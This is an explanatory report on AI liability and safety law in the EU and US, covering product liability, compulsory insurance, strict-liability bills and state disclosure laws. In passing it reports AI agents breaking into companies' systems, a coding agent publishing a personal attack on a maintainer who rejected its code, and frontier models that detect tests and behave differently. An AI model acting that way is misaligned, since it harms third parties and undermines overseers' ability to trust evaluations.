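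The new Product Liability Directive would give Anna a strong claim for her broken hip. She could claim her medical costs and lost wages, plus compensation for pain if her country's law allows it. She would not have to prove carelessness, and the later-defect defence would fail because the company supplied the update. She could ask for the update's test records. If the company refused to produce them, the court would presume a defect, and it might do so anyway because a tenfold overdose looks like an obvious malfunction. She could also claim the cost of restoring the photographs, unless she had a free backup. If the agent had caused a medically recognised psychological illness, the directive would cover that too.

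The new product liability rules would not cover Anna's €20,000 loss, because it is pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury to a person or damage to property. Her lost wages count only because they resulted from her injury. Anna could still sue for breach of contract, but the contract might leave the loss with her. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses from an AI agent, although EU law strikes down some unfair terms in consumer contracts.

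The proposed AI Liability Directive covered any type of damage and any type of victim, including companies, so it could in principle have helped with the €20,000, but in practice it might not have helped much. Anna would have had to prove carelessness, perhaps by showing that the company skipped its tests. The proposal's disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and an agent that pays household bills would probably not have been one, so she probably could not have used the rule to get the test records. The proposal would also have left each country to decide which losses its courts compensate. French law is fairly generous about pure economic loss, while German negligence law generally is not.

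Suppose the agent cannot control the dispenser and only tells Anna the wrong dose, which she takes. Her injury is the same, but her claim under the new directive is much less certain, because information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old rules, that a newspaper was not liable as a manufacturer for a column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. An AI developer would compare its system's answers to that column. Anna would reply that the newspaper printed a fixed text, but her answer was produced by a program, which is a product. Her argument seems stronger, but no court appears to have decided the point.

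The AI Liability Directive would have been no better for her. It excluded harm that occurs when a person considers an AI system's advice and then acts on it. The European Commission reasoned that a victim can trace such harm to a human decision, so proving the cause is no harder than usual. That makes some sense when the victim is a patient who can sue the doctor who acted on the advice, but little when the victim followed the advice herself.

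The new directive also does not cover discrimination. If a bank's AI system refused Anna a loan because of her ethnicity, she would have to rely on equality law, which already requires a defendant to disprove discrimination once the victim has shown facts that suggest it. Those facts are difficult to find, and the dropped proposal could have given her the bank's records before she sued, because credit scoring is high-risk under the AI Act.

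But if a loan officer had read the score and then refused her, the bank could have argued that a human made the decision. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that judges could have rejected this argument. The Court of Justice has treated a credit score as a decision in itself when a lender relies on it heavily, and judges could have reasoned similarly about other AI recommendations.

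### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the plan, said some proposals on the withdrawal list had been stuck for years, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*. The Commission made the final decision to withdraw the directive in July and published it in October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

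Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave a different reason, which was that member states would have applied the rules differently (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). This is a weak argument for having no common rules, since each country then uses its own. It is a better argument for an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state. A study for the Parliament had recommended one in September 2024, covering all software and not just AI (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*).

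Others suspected American pressure, because the announcement came just after Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, sued the Commission for documents about the decision. The timing is suggestive, but the Verfassungsblog article points out that the proposal already had poor prospects before the summit.

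Many opponents thought the proposal was unnecessary. Industry groups said the revised Product Liability Directive already dealt with the problem, and the Parliament's internal market committee called a second law premature. They were largely right about physical injuries from a defective system, because the Product Liability Directive does not require proof of carelessness and its disclosure rule is not limited to high-risk systems. Their argument is much weaker for financial loss, discrimination, and harm caused by a careless user of an AI system that works as designed.

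Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the proposal through the Parliament, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He predicted that 27 different legal systems would suffocate European start-ups, and noted that the liability law would have applied only after AI had caused harm, whereas the AI Act regulates companies in advance. The Commission had also expected the proposal to help business, estimating in 2022 that it would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. Both probably overstated the benefit. The proposal would have changed how victims prove negligence but kept the 27 national definitions of it, so companies would still have needed lawyers in each country. For that reason, the Verfassungsblog article concludes that the withdrawal hurt victims more than companies.

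In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, Socialists and Greens called for a new AI liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The new Product Liability Directive already does this for AI that injures people. It would do little about the break-ins, because it compensates only people, not companies, and a developer can avoid liability by proving that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service. Van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers testing and development.

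Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Regulators can fine a company under that act, but the money does not go to the people the company harmed.

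## Proposals for strict liability and compulsory insurance

Europe's new rules can make an AI company pay for an injury such as a broken hip, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. This limit rarely matters in ordinary accidents, but it would matter a great deal if a frontier model helped someone start an epidemic or disable a power grid. Several proposals would change how the law deals with harm on that scale.

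Liability appeals to people in Washington who otherwise disagree about regulating AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts are less confident, partly because few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

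### What a company can lose

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of causing harm *L*, and its developer has assets *A*. If *A* is at least as large as *L*, the developer's expected liability is *p* × *L*, which equals the expected harm. The judgment-proof problem arises when *A* is smaller than *L*, because a court can then collect only *A*, so the developer weighs *p* × *A* when it decides how careful to be.

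Take a developer with $10 billion whose next model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Assume that each $10 million it spends on safety halves that chance, and that it must pay whenever the disaster happens.

| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1 in 200 | $500 million | $50 million |
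| $20 million | 1 in 400 | $250 million | $25 million |
| $30 million | 1 in 800 | $125 million | $12.5 million |
| $40 million | 1 in 1,600 | $62.5 million | $6.3 million |
| $50 million | 1 in 3,200 | $31.3 million | $3.1 million |
| $60 million | 1 in 6,400 | $15.6 million | $1.6 million |
| $70 million | 1 in 12,800 | $7.8 million | $0.8 million |

For society, the sixth $10 million is still worth spending, because it reduces expected harm by almost $16 million, but the seventh is not. The developer stops after the third, because a fourth would save it only about $6 million. It therefore spends $30 million instead of the $60 million that would be best for society, and the disaster is eight times as likely as it would be with the full amount.

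The companies behind the largest models have far more than $10 billion, so they already have good reason to avoid a $100 billion disaster. But they could not pay for the worst disasters. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Much of an AI company's value also depends on investors' expectations of future profits, which would probably collapse after a disaster, when victims needed compensation.

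### Strict liability and near misses

Strict liability does not solve this problem. The table already assumes that the developer pays whether or not it was careless, and the payment still stops at $30 million.

Negligence can even work better than strict liability for a company that could pay part of the damage, as Shavell showed in 1986. If the same developer had $40 billion, it would spend $50 million on safety under strict liability, because another $10 million would reduce its expected liability by only about $6 million. Under negligence, if courts considered $60 million reasonable, it would spend the full amount, because the last $10 million would remove its liability altogether. This assumes that a court can work out the right figure, which would be very difficult where a frontier model is involved.

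Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed another solution in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop.

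Suppose there are 40 such near misses for every catastrophe. The developer with $10 billion would leave $90 billion of a $100 billion catastrophe unpaid, which is $2.25 billion for each near miss. If the developer expects to pay that amount for every near miss, as well as everything it owns for a catastrophe, its expected liability again equals *p* × *L*.

But nobody knows whether the right number is 40 or 4,000, and a catastrophe might come without any near misses. A developer could also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. And a $2.25 billion penalty would give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal would need a reliable way to detect them.

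American constitutional law is another obstacle to Weil's approach. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's compensation, and in 2007 it barred juries from using them to punish harm to people outside the case. If a near miss did $50 million of damage, Weil's approach would require punitive damages of 45 times that amount. He continues to argue for reform, and *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes to make companies responsible for catastrophic risks and for what their systems do.

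### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A legislature could instead require companies to carry liability insurance before releasing frontier models. Suppose the $10 billion developer had to buy $100 billion of cover from an insurer that could see its safety work. The insurer would charge at least $125 million if the developer spent $30 million on safety, but perhaps only $16 million if it spent $60 million. The extra $30 million would save the developer more than three times that amount in premiums.

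If the insurer could not tell a careful developer from a careless one, it would have to charge both the same premium. A fully insured developer would then have no financial reason to spend even the first $10 million on precautions. This problem, which economists call moral hazard, means that a badly designed insurance requirement could make disasters more likely.

Nuclear power is the usual precedent. In the 1950s American companies were reluctant to build reactors while they faced unlimited claims, and insurers would cover only part of the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required large reactors to carry the $60 million of insurance then available, added $500 million of government cover, and capped liability at the total. The industry has since taken over most of the government's share. Each site now carries $500 million of cover from a pool of private insurers. After a larger accident,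 every operator would contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. If that ran out, Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

Many other countries follow treaties that make a nuclear reactor's operator strictly liable for accidents and protect everyone else from being sued. A victim cannot sue the company that supplied a faulty valve, but she can claim from the operator without proving who was at fault. Because only the operator is liable, suppliers do not each have to insure against the same accident. America achieves something similar by having the operator's insurance cover its suppliers and by making operators give up most of their defences after a serious release of radiation.

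*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) notes that the cap limits what the industry pays but not the damage. Japan does not cap its operators' liability, but it requires only ¥120 billion of insurance or similar security per site. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times that amount, and the Japanese state had to take control of the operator to keep it in business.

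### When insurers make an industry safer

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) makes a detailed case for compulsory insurance in frontier AI. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, though the company did not fund the paper. In earlier work on nuclear power, he recommended strict, limited and exclusive liability for AI developers, similar to a reactor operator's liability under the nuclear liability treaties.

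Trout argues that insurers reduce harm only when their efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard they create. Insurers can inspect a company, base its premium on its risk, require a deductible, or refuse to cover it. Some insurers have paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information.

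Trout expects insurers to do the most good where other pressures are weak. A company whose product injures its own customers will lose business, so it has some reason to be careful even without insurance. That pressure is weaker in an epidemic, whose victims may never have bought anything from the developer. How much good insurers do also depends on their type and on how they compete. Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual insurer owned jointly by the developers. With no competitors, it could turn down a careless developer without losing the business to a more lenient insurer. A developer could not satisfy the requirement by setting up its own insurer, because that would not put anyone else's money at risk.

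For the richest developers, the judgment-proof problem is a weak argument for this plan. A $20 billion policy hardly adds to what a company worth $1 trillion already stands to lose, and might make it less careful. Trout's better argument is that developers misjudge risk because they are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and much of the benefit of one company's safety research goes to its rivals. An insurer with $20 billion at stake might see the danger more clearly. But it would have to assess a frontier model's catastrophic risks without simply trusting the developer, and no insurer has yet shown that it can.

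A mutual would also have trouble spreading the risk. America has more than 90 reactors, which are unlikely to fail together. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and a flaw in one popular model could cause losses everywhere it runs. No insurer could cover the worst disasters. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2024, less than a twentieth of the Covid estimate. Governments would have to pay for the rest. Insurance for the first $20 billion could still be useful, because some precautions against a disaster of that size should also help prevent larger ones.

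### What insurers are doing now

Insurers have so far been wary of covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. WR Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

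Other insurers see a new market. Munich Re has offered performance guarantees for AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that can pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. Trout's employer audits AI agents against its own safety standard and insures them.

Insurers could learn from this work how to inspect AI systems, but most of it concerns routine losses at businesses that use AI. Developers have much less cover than a catastrophe would require. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. If a legislature required $20 billion of cover tomorrow, insurers might all refuse to sell it, and the requirement would then effectively ban new frontier models. Congress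 avoided that outcome for nuclear power by having the government provide most of the cover at first.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The most far-reaching proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks. A developer would be strictly liable if its frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove that the model was defective. The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and are powerful enough to cause harm on that scale.

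Deployers and users would be exempt from the new liability, and developers could not shift it to them by contract. This resembles how the law treats nuclear operators, except that victims could still sue others under existing law. The institute's summary mentions neither a cap on liability nor compulsory insurance. Without compulsory insurance, a developer with $10 billion in assets could still lose no more than that, even if the damage were greater.

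The thresholds apply to a single event or to any 12-month period, and the 12-month option could cover much more than the bioweapons and infrastructure failures that the institute emphasises. If mistakes in ChatGPT's health advice caused 100 deaths in a year, OpenAI might be strictly liable for all of them, however many deaths ChatGPT's other answers had prevented. A legislature could avoid this by counting only deaths from the same incident or the same flaw.

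Misuse is a harder problem. The Institute for Law & AI has told senators that existing law will do too little to deter it, and the prospect of damages is more likely to influence a developer than a terrorist. But a model might add very little to what a terrorist could have learned in a library, and a court would have to decide whether the attack would have happened without the model. A nuclear operator is liable for what third parties do if the operator's security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues would apply that principle to AI companies. The model bill is stricter because even a developer with excellent security would have to pay.

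The bill would probably discourage open models most. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving versions other people built from it. The developer cannot take the weights back or see how people use them, so its only sure protection is not to publish. Researchers and small businesses would lose free models, while a foreign developer with no American assets could ignore a judgment against it. The bill exempts models that are not powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but a developer may not know in advance whether a court would exempt its model.

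### Bills for ordinary harm

Most of the other proposals would also cover smaller losses. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model and allow courts to hold deployers and distributors liable as well. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems to be products and allow claims for negligent design, inadequate warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous defects, according to the Drug & Device Law Blog (2025). Only the last type of claim involves strict liability, and the victim would still have to prove a defect.

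The AI LEAD Act also addresses part of the judgment-proof problem. A deployer that modified or misused a system could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). If the developer had gone bankrupt, the victim could still sue the deployer.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act of March 2026 takes a similar approach. It would let people sue over financial loss, damage to reputation and mental anguish as well as physical injury, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). Financial loss could include cases like the €20,000 Anna's agent sent to a fraudster. Allowing such a wide range of claims would compensate more people, but it would also give developers more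 reason to keep agents away from money or from subjects that might upset someone.

In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from AI agents. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. A narrower bill on hacking by AI agents, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a few days earlier, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

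*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes an incident from February 2026 that illustrates the gap Trahan wants to fill. A volunteer who maintained a piece of software rejected a contribution from an AI coding agent, and the agent reportedly published a personal attack on him. Its operator had given it broad freedom and had not read the post. The volunteer had no contract with the operator or the developer, and might struggle to prove that either had been careless. Strict liability would give someone in his position a simpler claim, but making the developer pay would let off an operator who could have prevented the attack by reading the post. Yao proposes that courts use the agent's logs to work out who authorised what, and divide responsibility accordingly.

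### Safe harbours

Some legislators are more worried about excessive liability, and would protect developers that meet a stated standard. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, originally proposed that the attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could then have used its certificate as a defence if the model injured someone. Specialists may well judge a model's safety better than a jury would. But developers would choose their own certifier, so the most lenient certifier might get the most business.

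A certificate can also go out of date. A model that was safe in January may be dangerous by June because its developer has connected it to new tools or someone has found a way around its safeguards. Unless the certificate expires quickly, or lapses when the developer learns of a new danger, the law would continue to protect the developer for having met a standard that is no longer adequate.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers only AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in their work. According to PYMNTS, developers would get immunity for the tools' errors only if they published key design specifications and a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits. They would also have to update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant failure. NBC News reports that the immunity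 would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

The professional would remain responsible to the client, which works well when the professional has been careless. But if a radiologist reasonably relies on a well-documented tool and it misses a tumour, she has not been negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient bears the loss. Patients might still gain overall if fear of lawsuits is keeping good tools away from doctors, although having to publish design specifications could put some developers off.

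### What has become law

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. California has enacted a more modest rule, AB 316, which stops companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that it acted autonomously. Yao points out that the rule does not settle how the developer and the user should divide the loss.

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and are preparing legislation on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). To become law, that legislation will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, and his administration prefers to rely on existing liability law.

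## State disclosure laws and the federal bills that would replace or extend them

American legislators have been more willing to make AI developers describe their risks than to make them pay for a catastrophe. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest developers to report serious incidents to the state and to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Developers do not need permission under these laws to release a model. A developer that honestly publishes weak precautions and follows them has probably complied, though a victim's lawyer might later show the document to a jury.

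### Why California turned to disclosure

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. According to *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris, 2025), the bill would have made developers liable if a model caused mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. Amendments from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have added a state board for frontier models and mandatory third-party audits from 2028.

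Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and said a California-only law had to rest on evidence. He then appointed a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that the state begin by collecting that evidence through public disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

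Stein and Harris complained that the experts had barely considered liability, and compared the exercise to the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies. The comparison was too harsh, because Wiener wrote many of the recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). But they were right to worry about liability, which the law leaves to the courts.

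### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that these larger developers must write a framework that covers independent assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights and incident response. They must review it every year.

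The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models. This goes further than product liability law, which does not cover a model that never leaves the company. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model. They must also report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

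A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill set no particular standards and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage such risks. A developer must follow the framework it publishes, but it decides most of the contents.

New York nearly adopted a stricter rule, a ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have required a judgment about how safe a model has to be. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments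 she signed in March 2026 removed the ban and made the law much more like SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's, and its law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year starting in 2028. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan considers this requirement the law's main distinguishing feature.

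Audits can miss what employees know. California bars developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger, but only if those employees work on safety risks. An engineer in another department who noticed a false statement would have to rely on other laws for protection. California also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Zweifel-Keegan lists whistleblower protection among the features that all three states share, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on it. Employees in New York would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

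The maximum fines in the three states are small, between $1 million and $3 million according to Zweifel-Keegan. A company with $30 billion of annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. A fine would probably hurt such a company mostly through bad publicity and by helping people who sue it over an injury.

State capacity may matter more than the fines. In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the reports go to an office that mostly prepares for earthquakes, floods and wildfires. New York originally planned to send developers' safety plans to its attorney general. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive them instead. That department has long examined banks and insurers, can write detailed rules under the amended act, and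 funds its work by charging the companies it supervises. It would still have to recruit people who can read a frontier developer's test results. It is unclear how many such people any of the three states employs.

### The first year in California

Most large developers had published frameworks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI followed over the next two years. Anthropic added a separate document for the California law in December 2025. Since January 2026, developers can face a penalty for breaking a published framework or making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

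The frameworks were not especially impressive when the law took effect. In December 2025, an expert panel for the Future of Life Institute gave no developer more than a C+ for safety overall or more than a D for its plans to control extremely capable systems. No comparable review seems to exist of how well developers have followed their frameworks since then.

One accusation did test the law. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated "high" for hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required for models with that rating. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

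This accusation was possible only because OpenAI had published its framework. But OpenAI both wrote the rule and interpreted it, and no outside body had to decide whether its interpretation was right. As of early December 2026, the attorney general does not appear to have acted publicly on the accusation or brought any case under SB 53. He could be investigating in private, and a law can influence companies without a prosecution, so the absence of cases is weak evidence of whether developers are complying.

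Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incident reports without identifying the companies. The summaries should at least show how often developers use the reporting system.

### Does disclosure change conduct?

Restaurant hygiene grades are the favourite example of disclosure that works. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the grade from their latest inspection. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues argued that an earlier salmonella outbreak had produced most of the apparent improvement. Even if Jin and Leslie were right, they studied grades awarded by county inspectors who had visited each kitchen, rather than restaurants' own reports.

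SB 53 does not provide for an inspector to check whether developers keep their promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, argues that the state will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find out. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

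Punishing a company for breaking its safety commitments gives it a reason to commit to less. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its voluntary safety policy and dropped a pledge to stop developing a model if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. The change may have been unrelated to SB 53, since Anthropic keeps a separate framework for California. But California would also allow a developer to weaken that framework as long as it published the new version and explained why. Several of the federal proposals include minimum standards to prevent this.

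Rost (2026) argues more fundamentally, in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, that disclosure is not enough to assess some frontier models. He contrasts them with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret, but a statistician could assess the formula if a court forced its disclosure. Some frontier models can detect when they are being tested and then behave differently. Published test results would not reveal this, and Rost argues that even complete access to the weights and training records would not be enough.

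Rost rated the systems himself and presents his conclusions as hypotheses. He also concedes that the most capable models have the weakest oversight, which makes it hard to tell whether capability or weak oversight causes the trouble. His objection would apply to an auditor as much as to a reader of published reports. But many of a developer's promises don't concern how a model behaves under test. An auditor can find out whether the company restricted access to its weights, ran the tests it described, or released a model over the objections of its safety staff.

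The three disclosure laws have done little to delay AI's benefits, because they do not hold up any release. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), the congresswoman who drafted the CLAIM Act, notes that many of the world's leading AI companies remain in California a year after critics warned that rules would make America lose its lead. This suggests that SB 53 has not driven them away, but it is weak evidence that stricter rules would be harmless, since SB 53 requires little that these companies were not already doing.

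### Preemption and the December 2025 order

A federal safety law could set a minimum (a "floor") or a maximum (a "ceiling") for state requirements. If it required developers to report incidents within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor, but a ceiling would void it.

In 2025 House Republicans voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, although Congress had passed almost no AI rules of its own. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Trahan writes that the White House then tried and failed to attach a similar ban to a defence bill.

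On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that directed the Attorney General to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force must persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal rule.

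Opponents of a state disclosure law could argue that a state may not burden commerce in the rest of the country. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how farmers house pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Opponents could also argue that forcing a company to publish its views violates the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and other controversial content. AI developers could say that having to publish a framework also forces them to express opinions on a controversial subject. California would answer that a framework resembles the safety information many other industries have to provide.

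The task force does not seem to have brought these arguments to court against the frontier laws. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado, but that case challenged a law on discrimination by automated systems. SB 53 has stayed in force, New York amended its law three months after the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law seven months after the order.

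The best argument for preemption is that developers sell the same model everywhere. The sponsors of the main House proposal argued in an op-ed that a national standard would protect people in every state and spare companies from dozens of different systems, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*. For frontier safety, the burden of complying with different state laws is still modest because New York copied much of its law from California's. It could grow if other states wrote their own definitions or chose incompatible audits. The main argument against barring stricter state laws is that Congress rarely updates its laws on technology, so states would be unable to respond to a danger Congress had failed to foresee.

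### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released that House proposal in early June 2026 as a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It took the basic duties from the state laws and added private inspectors. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire an "independent verification organisation", or IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the IVO would have checked every six months whether the developer was following the law and whether its precautions were adequate. Fines could have reached $1 million a day.

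In return, the draft would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, described SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws that the draft would "federalize", and listed other laws under the heading of preemption. Roll Call points out that the draft itself contained no such distinction. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal rules but not the overridden state laws.

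The word "development" could also have caused disputes. The draft preserved state laws about what happens when or after a company deploys a model. SB 53 requires a transparency report at deployment, but much of the report concerns tests the developer ran earlier, so lawyers could have argued either way about whether the draft preserved that requirement.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preempting the states would be a "generational mistake". NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, liked much of the draft but feared that its "aggressive auditing regime" would expose trade secrets.

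Trahan and Obernolte responded in July with the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill that covers only catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes three groups of developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, would also need a framework that met federal minimum requirements, and an annual audit of whether it complied. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion of such spending, would need an IVO to continuously assess whether its precautions were good enough.

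Counting spending as well as revenue is an improvement on the state laws, because a company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers. But a developer has to pass both thresholds, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion and sold nothing would have only the duties of the smallest group. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation, but the summary includes no power to lower them.

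The IVO would also apply an odd standard, which is whether a developer's precautions ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is likely to produce $100 billion of benefits and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Its expected harm is $10 billion, so it would pass easily. If another $50 million of testing would halve the chance of disaster, it would reduce expected harm by $5 billion, and Judge Hand's test for negligence would require it. The FRONTIER Act's test compares only the totals, so the more useful a model is, the more avoidable danger its developer could leave in place. Regulations might correct this, but correcting the definition would be safer.

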